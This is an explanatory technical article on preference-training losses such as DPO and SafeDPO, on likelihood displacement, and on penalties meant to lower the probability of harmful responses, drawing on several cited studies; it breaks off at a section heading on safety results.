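# Penalties that lower the probability of harmful responses in preference training

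## What preference training fixes and what it leaves free

Preference training is a late stage in making a chat assistant. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions, collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled by which is better, and adjust the model until it favours the better one. They use this method to make answers more helpful and to make the model less likely to produce harmful text, such as instructions for a crime. Ranking responses may not be enough for safety, which depends on how probable the harmful response is, because a ranking only determines whether another response is more probable. Several research groups have therefore changed the training objective so that it specifically lowers the probability of the harmful response.

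### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write in essentially this form:

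π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, y₁, y₂ and so on are its tokens, and π is the model. The product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The same response has a log-probability of −69.3. A log-probability of zero would mean certainty, and a more negative number means a less likely response. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so when one response becomes less likely, the others together become more likely by the same amount.

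Before any preference training, developers usually fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good written answers. They change the model's parameters (the numbers that training can alter) so that the log-probability of each answer rises. This target is absolute in that it applies to each answer on its own. But good demonstrations are expensive, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one. So developers usually then sample two responses from the fine-tuned model and ask a person, or another model, to choose the better one.

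In an invented example, the prompt is "My sister's diary has a little lock on it. How can I read it?" Response A suggests leaving the diary alone and asking her what is wrong. Response B suggests looking for the key in her desk while she is out and putting everything back afterwards. If the person chooses A, A is the preferred response, y_w, and B is the rejected response, y_l (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser").

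### The DPO loss

The older way to use such pairs is to train a second model, a reward model, to predict people's choices, and then to train the language model by reinforcement learning to score well on it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the second model and trains on the pairs directly. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model π_ref, and measures every change against it. For a response y, let

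u(y) = β · log [ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where π_θ is the model in training, θ stands for its parameters, and β is a positive constant that the developer sets. The logarithm of the ratio is the log-ratio: zero if the response is as likely as before, positive if it has become more likely, negative if less. In the objective from which DPO derives, β is the price of departing from the reference model. Write u_w and u_l for the values of the preferred and the rejected response. The loss for one pair is then

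L = −log σ(u_w − u_l), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference u_w − u_l is the margin, and σ of the margin is the model's implied probability that a judge would prefer y_w. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which makes the observed choices more probable under the model on average.

Training proceeds by the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the loss fastest; each step goes the opposite way. For DPO the gradient is

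∇L = −β · σ(u_l − u_w) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ].

The bracket combines a direction that makes the preferred response more likely with one that makes the rejected response less likely. The factor in front, σ(u_l − u_w), is a weight that scales the pair's update. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of one half. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder version without the weight could make the model degenerate, so keeping a pair at full weight throughout training is not obviously an improvement.

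A lower loss requires only that the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens. Both responses come from the same parameters, so a single step changes both, and the bracket does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes more likely or that the rejected one becomes less likely.

### Only the margin counts

Suppose that after some training (u_w, u_l) is (1, −1). The margin is 2 and the loss is 0.127. If (u_w, u_l) were (−4, −6) instead, the margin would still be 2, so the loss and its weight would be the same.

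They are very different models. With β at 0.1, a plausible setting, the first pair of values means that the preferred response is about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model. The second means that it is about 2 × 10¹⁷ times less likely. These factors are so large because the changes in probability multiply over tokens. In a response of 200 tokens, the second case amounts to each token being about 18% less likely on average.

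Adding any constant c to both u_w and u_l likewise does not change u_w − u_l, so c has no effect on a loss that depends on the two responses only through this margin. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), for instance, replaces −log σ with the squared distance between the difference of the two log-ratios and a fixed target, 1/(2τ) in the notation of *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). Razin and colleagues treat DPO, IPO and several related losses as one family because they all depend only on the margin. SafeDPO, a safety variant of DPO, does too.

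This freedom follows from the theory behind DPO. A choice between two responses gives information only about the difference in their quality, not about the level of either. Rafailov and colleagues show that the reward implied by a model equals u(y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. This would be harmless if the data compared every possible response with every other. All the differences would then be fixed, and so would the levels, because the probabilities must add up to one. But real data contain only one or a few pairs per prompt, out of an astronomical number of possible responses. Both responses in a pair can therefore lose probability to responses that nobody compared.

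*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also states that DPO optimizes the relative margin between the preferred and rejected responses but does not directly constrain their absolute likelihoods. Several groups have observed both likelihoods fall in practice, an effect that Razin and colleagues named likelihood displacement.

### Why safety may ask for more

The missing constraint may not matter much for ordinary helpfulness. If the better of two summaries has become far more likely than the worse one, few people will mind how the gap arose. It can matter a good deal when the rejected response is harmful. Suppose (u_w, u_l) is (5, 0). The preferred response has become much more likely, the margin is 5, and the DPO weight is 0.007, about one seventy-fifth of its starting value, so training on this pair has nearly stopped. But u_l is zero, so the harmful response is exactly as likely as it was before training.

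Even a large gain for the preferred response doesn't force the harmful one's probability down noticeably, because single responses are so improbable to begin with. If the preferred response started at a log-probability of −150 and β is 0.1, then u_w = 5 brings it to −100. That is still a probability of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, too small to noticeably reduce the probability of other responses.

This is an extreme case, and DPO's gradient does push against the rejected response from the first step. It shows what the loss permits, which need not be what usually happens. But the mismatch with the aim is real. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, state that aim as a hard constraint: unsafe responses must receive zero probability. That is a demand on a level, and a loss of margins contains no level. (Their own answer runs through a theoretical optimum in which the constraint holds, so the objection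 is to what training reaches in finite time.)

### Safety labels and the PKU-SafeRLHF data

To penalize harmful responses in particular, a developer has to know which responses are harmful, and the ranking alone is not enough to identify them. The worse of two safe recipes is rejected even though it is harmless. In the diary example, people asked only about helpfulness may well choose the harmful response, B, because it answers the question and A does not.

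In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by separating the judgments. Their annotators first labeled each response individually, as "safe" only if the question and answer together posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared the two responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Both responses in a pair can be safe, or both unsafe, because the labels are independent of the rankings. For the diary pair, an annotator would presumably label A safe and B unsafe, rank B first for helpfulness, and rank A first for harmlessness. Plain DPO on the helpfulness ranking would then train the model towards B, the harmful response.

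Much of the work on safety in preference training uses data of this kind from Peking University. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, describe 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels. The labels cover 19 categories and grade unsafe pairs at three levels of severity. Models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, under instructions to request things that a model should not answer, and small Llama-family models wrote the responses. Ji and colleagues count 166,800 items of preference data, while *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) counts 83,400 entries, each with one question and two responses. Ji and colleagues' count is twice as high probably because they had annotators judge the same pairs in two ways, with separate rankings and with a single overall ranking, and counted both. Kim and colleagues use a smaller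 version, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, with about 27,000 entries for training and 3,000 for testing.

The labels are good but contain some mistakes. In Ji and colleagues' quality checks, the crowdworkers agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time, even though GPT-4 had helped with the annotation. Any loss that acts on the safety label will lower the probability of a response that an annotator wrongly marked unsafe, just as it would for a dangerous one.

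### Three meanings of "asymmetric"

In the strict sense, an asymmetric penalty is a term P(u_h) added to the loss, where u_h is the scaled log-ratio of a response labeled "unsafe", and P increases with u_h and depends on no other response. The term falls when the harmful response becomes less likely, whatever happens to the preferred one. "Absolute penalty" is a clearer name. A simple example is P(u_h) = −log σ(−u_h), whose slope is one half when u_h is zero and shrinks toward zero only as the harmful response becomes less likely. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) uses only such a term as its loss. Because the term needs no comparison, a developer can apply it to both responses in a pair when both are harmful.

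People also use "asymmetric" for two milder changes, and the differences matter.

Increasing the required margin keeps the comparison but requires a larger gap between the two responses. SafeDPO does this for pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, with the loss −log σ(u_w − u_l − Δ), where the developer chooses a positive Δ. With Δ = 5, the weight of the pair at (5, 0) returns to one half, so training continues. But it can continue by raising the preferred response to 10 and leaving the harmful one at zero. SLiC-HF, an older method, also sets a required margin. In the form given in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), it adds a support term that directly raises the probability of a good response, which no margin can do.

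A heavier weight multiplies the whole loss of each pair that contains a harmful response. These pairs then count for more relative to the others, much as if the model saw them more often. At (5, 0), a tenfold weight raises the pull from 0.007 to 0.07, and restoring it to one half would take a weight of about 75. The same weight would also apply at the start of training, when the pull was already strong.

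The table compares the options at (5, 0). "Push" is the slope of the loss with respect to u_l, which measures how strongly the loss favours a less likely harmful response. The last two columns give the loss before and after both responses fall by 5.

| Loss | Push at (5, 0) | Loss at (5, 0) | Loss at (0, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| DPO with required margin Δ = 5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
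| DPO with tenfold weight | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| DPO plus −log σ(−u_l) | 0.507 | 0.700 | 0.013 |

Only the absolute penalty distinguishes the last two columns, and the way it does so should concern developers. Under a margin-only loss, a joint fall in the probability of both responses does not raise the loss. With an absolute penalty and no support term, the same fall lowers it. The penalty keeps the harmful response from staying as likely as before, but it also rewards making the preferred response less likely, if the parameters move in a way that lowers both.

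Two questions apply to any objective of this kind. Does the preferred response, A, keep its probability, or does it lose probability along with the harmful response, B? And what does the model produce instead of B? The probability taken from B must go to other responses, which might include A, a curt refusal, nonsense, or another way of getting into the diary that no annotator saw.

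## When both responses become less likely

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing the average log-probability of a dataset's preferred responses before and after preference training. Displacement has occurred if both this average and the loss have fallen. The same test works for a single pair, where displacement has occurred if the preferred response is less likely after training than before.

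This definition includes harmless cases. The probability that a preferred response loses goes to other responses, which may be just as good. In the diary example, response A might lose probability to a reworded version of the same advice. Razin and colleagues call such a case benign. They call it catastrophic when the probability goes to responses substantially worse than the preferred one, such as advice to open the lock with a hairpin. The log-probabilities of A and B can be identical in the two cases, so a developer can only tell them apart by examining which other responses have become more likely.

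Developers can miss the fall in the preferred response's probability because they usually watch the loss, the margin and the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. Suppose u_w is 0.5, then −1, then −4 at three successive checkpoints, while u_l is −0.5, −3 and −8. The margin doubles each time, from 1 to 2 to 4, the loss falls and the ranking stays correct, although the preferred response has been losing probability since the first checkpoint. A separate plot of u_w would show this with almost no extra computation, because the loss already requires that number. A check early in training can still miss the decline. In *ACPO* (2026), which concerns models that process both images and text, the log-ratio of the preferred responses under DPO rose briefly and declined markedly after step 1000.

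### Experiments with a single prompt

In 2024 Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement occurs without long responses, contradictory labels or thousands of prompts competing for the same parameters. They trained on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. Each prompt presented a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They first fine-tuned three small open models on one-word answers to 1,000 such prompts. Then they ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens. To rule out unstable training as the cause of any displacement, they reported only the runs in which the loss fell throughout.

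The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over runs, and notable tokens that gained.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Fall in preferred token | Gains with a similar meaning | Gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "Yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variant of "No" | "Yes" and variants |
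| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "Yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. Many of the gains in other tokens were harmless because they went to variants of the same word, such as "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space before it, which the models treat as different tokens. But when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning also became more likely. After five steps of training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average.

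These results are a little weaker than the table suggests, because each fall is the largest between any two training steps, not necessarily from the first. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" rose steeply and then fell, but after 100 steps it was still 0.18 higher than at the start, so the run as a whole does not meet their definition of displacement. The rise of "Yes" at the expense of "No" was also temporary in OLMo-1B, where a lower-case "no" had taken most of the probability by step 25. In Gemma-2B, "yes" was among the three tokens that had gained the most probability after five steps in only two of ten runs. Still, a single pair is enough to make a preferred token's probability collapse, and the opposite answer can gain for a while.

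### Training a model to refuse, and getting the reverse

A one-word answer is far from a safety application, so Razin and colleagues also tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse dangerous requests more often. Both models already refused most of them. The training data came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 requests that a safe model should decline. The researchers removed 15 that lacked suitable human-labelled responses, trained on 85% of the rest (about 370 prompts), and tested on the others.

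For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model itself, and a judge model classified each as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it counted as the better response. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one. They then ran DPO for one pass through the data.

The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell similarly on the test prompts. The common tradeoff between safety and helpfulness does not explain these drops, because refusal was the only goal of the training.

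The preference pairs explain much of this. In over 70% of them, both responses were refusals, so the models mostly learned to prefer one refusal to another, much as the smaller models had learned to prefer "No" to "Never". Both refusals could lose probability while compliant answers gained it. Razin and colleagues checked this by training separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals, and the refusal rate fell in both cases. They also trained on "gold" pairs, which paired a human-labelled refusal with a human-labelled non-refusal. With these, the preferred responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop.

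The learning rate (the size of each training step) is one reason to treat these results with some caution. For the original pairs, Razin and colleagues chose the largest of five rates at which the loss still improved, which was fifty times the rate in the single-prompt experiments. The gold runs used a rate one fifth as large, so the pairs were not the only difference between the runs. The models were also small and from 2024. Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement is universal, and they point out that developers have used preference training successfully on many models.

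The experiment also shows a limit of any loss that targets harmful responses. A pair of refusals contains no harmful response, so a penalty tied to safety labels would not apply. If the loss still includes a DPO comparison between the two refusals, both can become less likely, as they did in this experiment.

### Why similar responses fall together

To compute the probability of the next token, a language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, the unembedding W. The model computes the token's score as the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, with higher scores giving higher probabilities.

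For one-token responses, a DPO step moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. The score of any token z therefore changes in proportion to

W_z · (W_w − W_l).

An invented example with lists of one number shows how this can go wrong. The number expresses how negative a word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", the step moves h by 1 − 2 = −1, towards less negative words. The score of "Never" falls by 2, "No" falls by 1, and "Yes" rises by 1. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", which is all the loss requires, but "Yes" gains the most.

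Real unembeddings have many more entries, and a training step also changes them, which pushes the preferred token's probability up. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Razin and colleagues prove that the downward pressure on the preferred token grows with the inner product W_w · W_l and when tokens that are already likely align with the difference W_w − W_l. They also show that if the hidden embedding is fixed, training on a single pair of tokens never lowers the preferred token's probability. The squeezing effect, which concentrates probability on what was already likely, was first derived in this simple setting, so the proof counts against explaining displacement by that effect alone.

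In longer responses the hidden embeddings matter as well. The model computes one for each stretch of text before a token, and an update that makes a rejected token less likely after one stretch also changes the predictions after other stretches with similar embeddings. From this Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. Then

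CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

where ‖H_w‖² is the inner product of H_w with itself. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. "Similarity" is a loose name for this, since two identical responses score zero. The score becomes positive when H_l reaches further than H_w in the direction of H_w, just as "Never" lies beyond "No" in the example above. Longer rejected responses therefore tend to score higher, because they add more embeddings to the sum and most of these point in broadly similar directions. A length-normalized version uses averages in place of sums.

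The derivation makes a large simplification by treating the hidden embedding of every stretch of text as a separate parameter that training can adjust freely. In a real model, the same network produces all the embeddings, so changing one alters others. The theory also describes only the direction of change at a given moment, under very small training steps. The score simplifies further by setting a collection of coefficients to one, although they can range from −2 to 2. On average, a little over 69% of them were positive in the models examined.

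The main evidence for CHES is that it predicted well which preference pairs would make the preferred response less likely. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by their CHES score. They then took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, in every model tested. Preferred responses in low-scoring groups gained probability. Two simpler measures failed to identify the pairs that caused the losses: the number of edits that turn one response into the other, and the similarity of the final hidden embeddings alone.

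### Removing pairs or adding a supervised term

If a minority of pairs does little damage, one remedy is to train only on those. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs in the refusal data with the lowest length-normalized scores, and refusal rates rose. They compared this with keeping all the pairs and adding a supervised term that rewards a higher log-probability for the preferred response. That term also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

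The filtered model was trained on only about 18 pairs (5% of about 370), and this much smaller amount of training weakens the case for filtering. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again above that. This fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that less training does less damage. Training on 18 randomly selected pairs would be a useful control. The separate runs on pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals do support the theory, since these pairs tended to have high scores. The weight of the supervised term was chosen from only three values, and other support terms may do better.

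Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, tested a different filter, with less encouraging results. They removed pairs whose two responses had nearly equal log-probabilities under the reference model. Across four versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, DPO on the remaining pairs performed about as well as DPO on all of them. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses with those of a strong baseline, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 32.9% with the filter and 32.6% without it. The experiment did not test Razin and colleagues' CHES measure, which uses embeddings, and AlpacaEval measures general quality, not refusal. But the results suggest that similar probability is a poor substitute for CHES.

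Chen and colleagues then used the removed pairs to test small random changes to the model's output layer, checking which ones made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely on average. They combined the results into a direction for the update, without computing the gradient of a preference loss. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose to 35.8%. Mistral-7B-Instruct also improved on AlpacaEval 2, but its win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 14.4% under ordinary DPO to 10.5%. Low-margin pairs apparently still contain useful information, although the benefit depends on the model and the benchmark.

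### Other explanations

Another possible cause, besides similar embeddings, is the supervised training before DPO. Razin and colleagues attribute this suggestion to Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024). Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of one half each, and preference training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22. When weighted by the reference model's own probabilities, the average log-ratio is negative after any change in the probabilities. Supervised training on the preferred responses makes the reference model's outputs resemble them, so their average log-probability should fall somewhat even if preference training works well.

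That may account for mild falls. It does not explain why "Yes" becomes more likely when a model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never", and Razin and colleagues found displacement even without a supervised phase. Without that phase, the probability of "Sure" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.99 to almost zero when the model was trained to prefer it to "Yes". Their results also limit a second explanation, proposed by Tajwar and colleagues in 2024, that models have too little capacity to fit all the pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model has plenty of capacity to fit one pair of tokens. Adding more pairs can still make displacement worse, even when their preferences do not contradict each other, so capacity and dataset size may affect its severity.

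Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trace displacement to the prompt-dependent term of the reward, which cancels out of the DPO loss. That term keeps the probabilities of all responses adding up to one. Without it, the loss doesn't penalize a drop in the total probability of the two responses being compared. In their example, responses A, B and C start at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the training data shows only that B is better than A. If A and B both lose probability, C gains it, even though the data includes no judgment of C.

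They propose a penalty on changes in the pair's total:

λ · ( log [ (π_θ(y_w) + π_θ(y_l)) / (π_ref(y_w) + π_ref(y_l)) ] )²

where λ sets its strength and the actual method uses length-normalized probabilities. The penalty is zero when the two responses together are as likely as under the reference model. In the example, B could rise to 0.5 and A fall to 0.2, leaving C at 0.3. With this addition to DPO, the preferred responses kept roughly their original likelihood throughout training on UltraFeedback.

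The missing term explains why displacement is possible, but a loss that depends only on the margin also allows both responses to become more likely. The embedding theory gives a reason why particular pairs fall, so the two accounts are compatible. The penalty has a drawback for safety, because when the pair's total has dropped, it pushes both responses up, even if the rejected one is harmful.

Im and colleagues also help explain why DPO can improve a model's writing while its preferred responses become less likely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest value within a response was typically around −10. A token at −10 is about 22,000 times less likely than before and can dominate the response's total. A large fall in log-probability may therefore come from a few unusual words, while the model still writes something very close to the preferred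 response. In mathematics, only a few answers are correct, so even a small departure from the preferred response can produce a wrong one. Razin and colleagues regard DPO's known losses on reasoning benchmarks as a form of catastrophic displacement.

### How persistent the fall is

Most early reports gave averages over a dataset, which don't show whether the same responses keep losing probability. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tracked each preferred response through four epochs. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, 99.63% of the preferred responses that had lost probability after the first epoch lost more in every later epoch. With Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the share was 35.57%. How often the decline continues under DPO therefore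 varies between training setups.

Their alternative, SquaredPO, reduced these shares to 4.21% and 1.64%. It changes the penalty for departing from the reference model in the objective from which DPO derives. For a response that is t times as likely as before, DPO's version of that penalty uses t log t, which is lowest at t = 0.37. Pipano and colleagues show that the same DPO loss also follows from a flawed objective that applies the penalty only to the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best solution reduces both responses in the pair to 0.37 of their original probability or less. SquaredPO uses (log t)²/2 instead, which is lowest at t = 1. With s for the unscaled log-ratio, its loss is

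L = −log σ( β · s_w · e^(−s_w) − β · s_l · e^(−s_l) ).

The factors e^(−s) make β effectively larger for a response that has lost probability. Pipano and colleagues expect this to pull a preferred response's probability back towards its original level when it falls. Preferred responses still became less likely on average, but much less so than under DPO. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that the new condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

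The smaller falls in probability seem to have come with better results in long training. After four epochs on TL;DR, a judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 34.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for SquaredPO. After one epoch, DPO was slightly ahead, at 51.8% to 50.8%, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Part of the effect probably comes from SquaredPO stopping earlier. Pipano and colleagues set β to 0.01. If the preferred response is unchanged and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −6, which makes it about 400 times less likely, the quantity inside σ is 24 and SquaredPO has practically stopped training on the pair. Under DPO with the same β, the margin is 0.06 and the pair keeps almost all of its starting weight. Stopping there may be sensible for summaries, but each token of a 200-token harmful response would be only about 3% less likely on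 average, and the model may still be quite capable of writing it.

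## SafeDPO: reordered pairs and a safety margin

SafeDPO (Kim et al., ICLR 2026) starts from the constraint that unsafe responses must have zero probability. The resulting method reorders some of the preference pairs and requires a larger margin. A developer needs safety labels and one extra constant, Δ, but no separate model to score helpfulness or harm.

### From a ban on unsafe responses to a loss

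The derivation starts from the objective behind DPO, which rewards helpfulness and charges for departing from the reference model:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here r(x, y) is the helpfulness of response y to prompt x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-ratio over the responses that the trained model produces. Kim and colleagues add the constraint that all of these responses must be safe, and then build the constraint into the reward:

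r_c(x, y) = r(x, y) if y is safe, and −∞ if y is unsafe.

The best possible model under this reward is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r_c(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Since exp(−∞) is zero, every unsafe response has a probability of zero, however helpful it is.

In the diary example, suppose only three responses exist. The reference model gives response A (ask the sister what is wrong) a probability of 0.2, response B (look for the key) 0.5, and a curt refusal 0.3. Let β be 0.1, A's reward 0.1, and the refusal's reward zero. B's probability drops to zero because it is unsafe. A's weight becomes 0.2 × e^(0.1/0.1), or about 0.54, and the refusal's stays at 0.3. Dividing each weight by their sum gives A a probability of 0.64 and the refusal 0.36. In this ideal solution, safe responses as a group can only gain probability, because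 they receive all that the unsafe ones lose.

Nobody can compute the ideal model directly, because the rewards are unknown and Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. Kim and colleagues therefore return to pairs, as in DPO. Under DPO's model of human choice, a judge prefers one response to another with probability σ(difference in reward). If one response is safe and the other unsafe, the difference is infinite and the safe response always wins. If both are safe, their rewards have not changed and the original helpfulness ranking stands. If both are unsafe, the difference is −∞ minus −∞, which has no value. This gives a simple rule for the data:

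- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

B ranks first for helpfulness in the diary pair, so the rule swaps the order and A becomes the preferred response. Kim and colleagues illustrate the resulting order on their conference poster with a user who is upset and might do something bad. An offer to help the user cope ranks highest, followed by a bare refusal and then encouragement to act on the feeling.

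Running DPO on the reordered pairs is already a complete version of SafeDPO. Kim and colleagues then add the margin, because they expect the swaps alone to suppress unsafe responses only gradually. With h = 1 for an unsafe response and h = 0 for a safe one, the full loss is

L = −log σ( u_w − u_l − (h_l − h_w) · Δ ).

After the reordering, h_l − h_w is 1 when the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe, and 0 when both are safe. So Δ affects only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. The main experiments use β = 0.1 and Δ = 10.

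### How Δ changes an update

The gradient for a mixed pair is

∇L = −β · σ(u_l − u_w + Δ) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ].

The bracket is the same as in DPO, and Δ appears only in the weight in front of it. For a single pair, Δ therefore determines how strongly and for how long training pushes, but has no influence on the direction. (It can change the direction of an update that averages over many pairs, because the mixed pairs then count for more than the pairs of two safe responses.)

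Setting Δ to 10 raises a pair's starting weight from one half to 0.99995, which only doubles it. The effect is larger once the margin has grown. At a margin of 5, the weight is 0.007 under DPO and 0.993 with Δ = 10. With Δ = 10, the weight falls to one half only when the margin reaches 10. Since β is 0.1, that requires a gap of 100 between the two log-ratios, which means the probability of the preferred response relative to the harmful one must have grown by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, about 3 × 10⁴³. If the whole gap came from the harmful response and that response had 200 tokens, each token would be 39% less likely on average.

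A larger margin does not always mean a safer model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, took 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and measured how much the prompt reduced a model's uncertainty about each response. They split the pairs in half by how much the two responses differed on this measure, and ran DPO on each half. The half with larger differences produced larger margins, but Mistral-7B scored slightly better (by 1.28%) on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, after training on the half with smaller differences.

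### Whether the harmful response must become less likely

Kim and colleagues prove that the basic SafeDPO loss equals the DPO loss for the ideal preferences, under which unsafe responses have zero probability. The loss still depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, with no absolute penalty on harmful ones. It can therefore fall because the preferred response becomes more likely, while the harmful one stays as likely as before training.

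If the margin keeps growing, though, the harmful response's probability must eventually fall. No probability exceeds one, so a preferred response that started at a log-probability of −150 can gain at most 150 nats. With β = 0.1, u_w can then never exceed 15, and any margin above 15 requires u_l to fall below zero. If training continued until the margin was infinite, the harmful response would end up with a probability of zero, as the theory predicts. But with Δ = 10, the weight at a margin of 15 is only 0.007, so training has little effect on the margin by the time the harmful response has to become less likely.

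Nothing comparable protects the preferred response, because the loss can keep falling while both responses lose probability. Δ doesn't change the direction of a pair's update, so a step that makes both responses less likely under DPO also does so under SafeDPO, where the update keeps its weight for much longer. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found that preferred responses became markedly less likely in Gemma-2 under both methods.

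Evidence that SafeDPO strongly suppresses harmful responses must therefore come from experiments. In practice, DPO's gradient updates usually lower the harmful response's probability, and a larger Δ makes them do so for longer.

### Prompts and pairs that drop out

The theory also assumes that, for every prompt, the reference model's total probability of giving a safe response is at least some fixed positive number. Kim and colleagues call this assumption mild because a refusal is always possible. It is mild as a condition for the ideal model to exist, but training also requires safe responses to appear in the data. If a model answers a dangerous prompt harmfully 99 times out of 100, two responses sampled from it will both be unsafe 98% of the time, and the rule will discard them. The prompts on which a model behaves worst may therefore contribute the fewest pairs. Developers could avoid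 this by writing refusals for such prompts, though that would take extra work.

The discarded share may be large in ordinary data too. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the reference model for their main experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, and it responded harmlessly to only 45.5% of the test prompts. If two of its responses to a prompt were independent, both would be unsafe about 30% of the time. The figure would be higher because harmful responses are more common for some prompts than others. This is only a rough guide to the training data, since other models wrote those responses.

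Kim and colleagues argue that discarding pairs of two unsafe responses loses nothing, because the ideal model never produces either response and the pairs therefore lie outside the ideal preference data. This is the weakest step in the derivation. The ideal model never produces the unsafe response in a mixed pair either, yet SafeDPO keeps mixed pairs and gets most of its training signal from them. The reward of −∞ shows only that comparing two unsafe responses is meaningless. Their safety labels are still meaningful, and an absolute penalty could use both labels to make each response less likely, but SafeDPO learns nothing from these labels.

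The rule also depends heavily on correct labels. If an annotator wrongly marks the more helpful of two safe responses as unsafe, the rule swaps the pair, and Δ makes training lower the helpful response's probability for longer. Binary labels also give a response with a minor flaw the same reward of −∞ as instructions for a serious crime.

### Safety results on PKU-SafeRLHF

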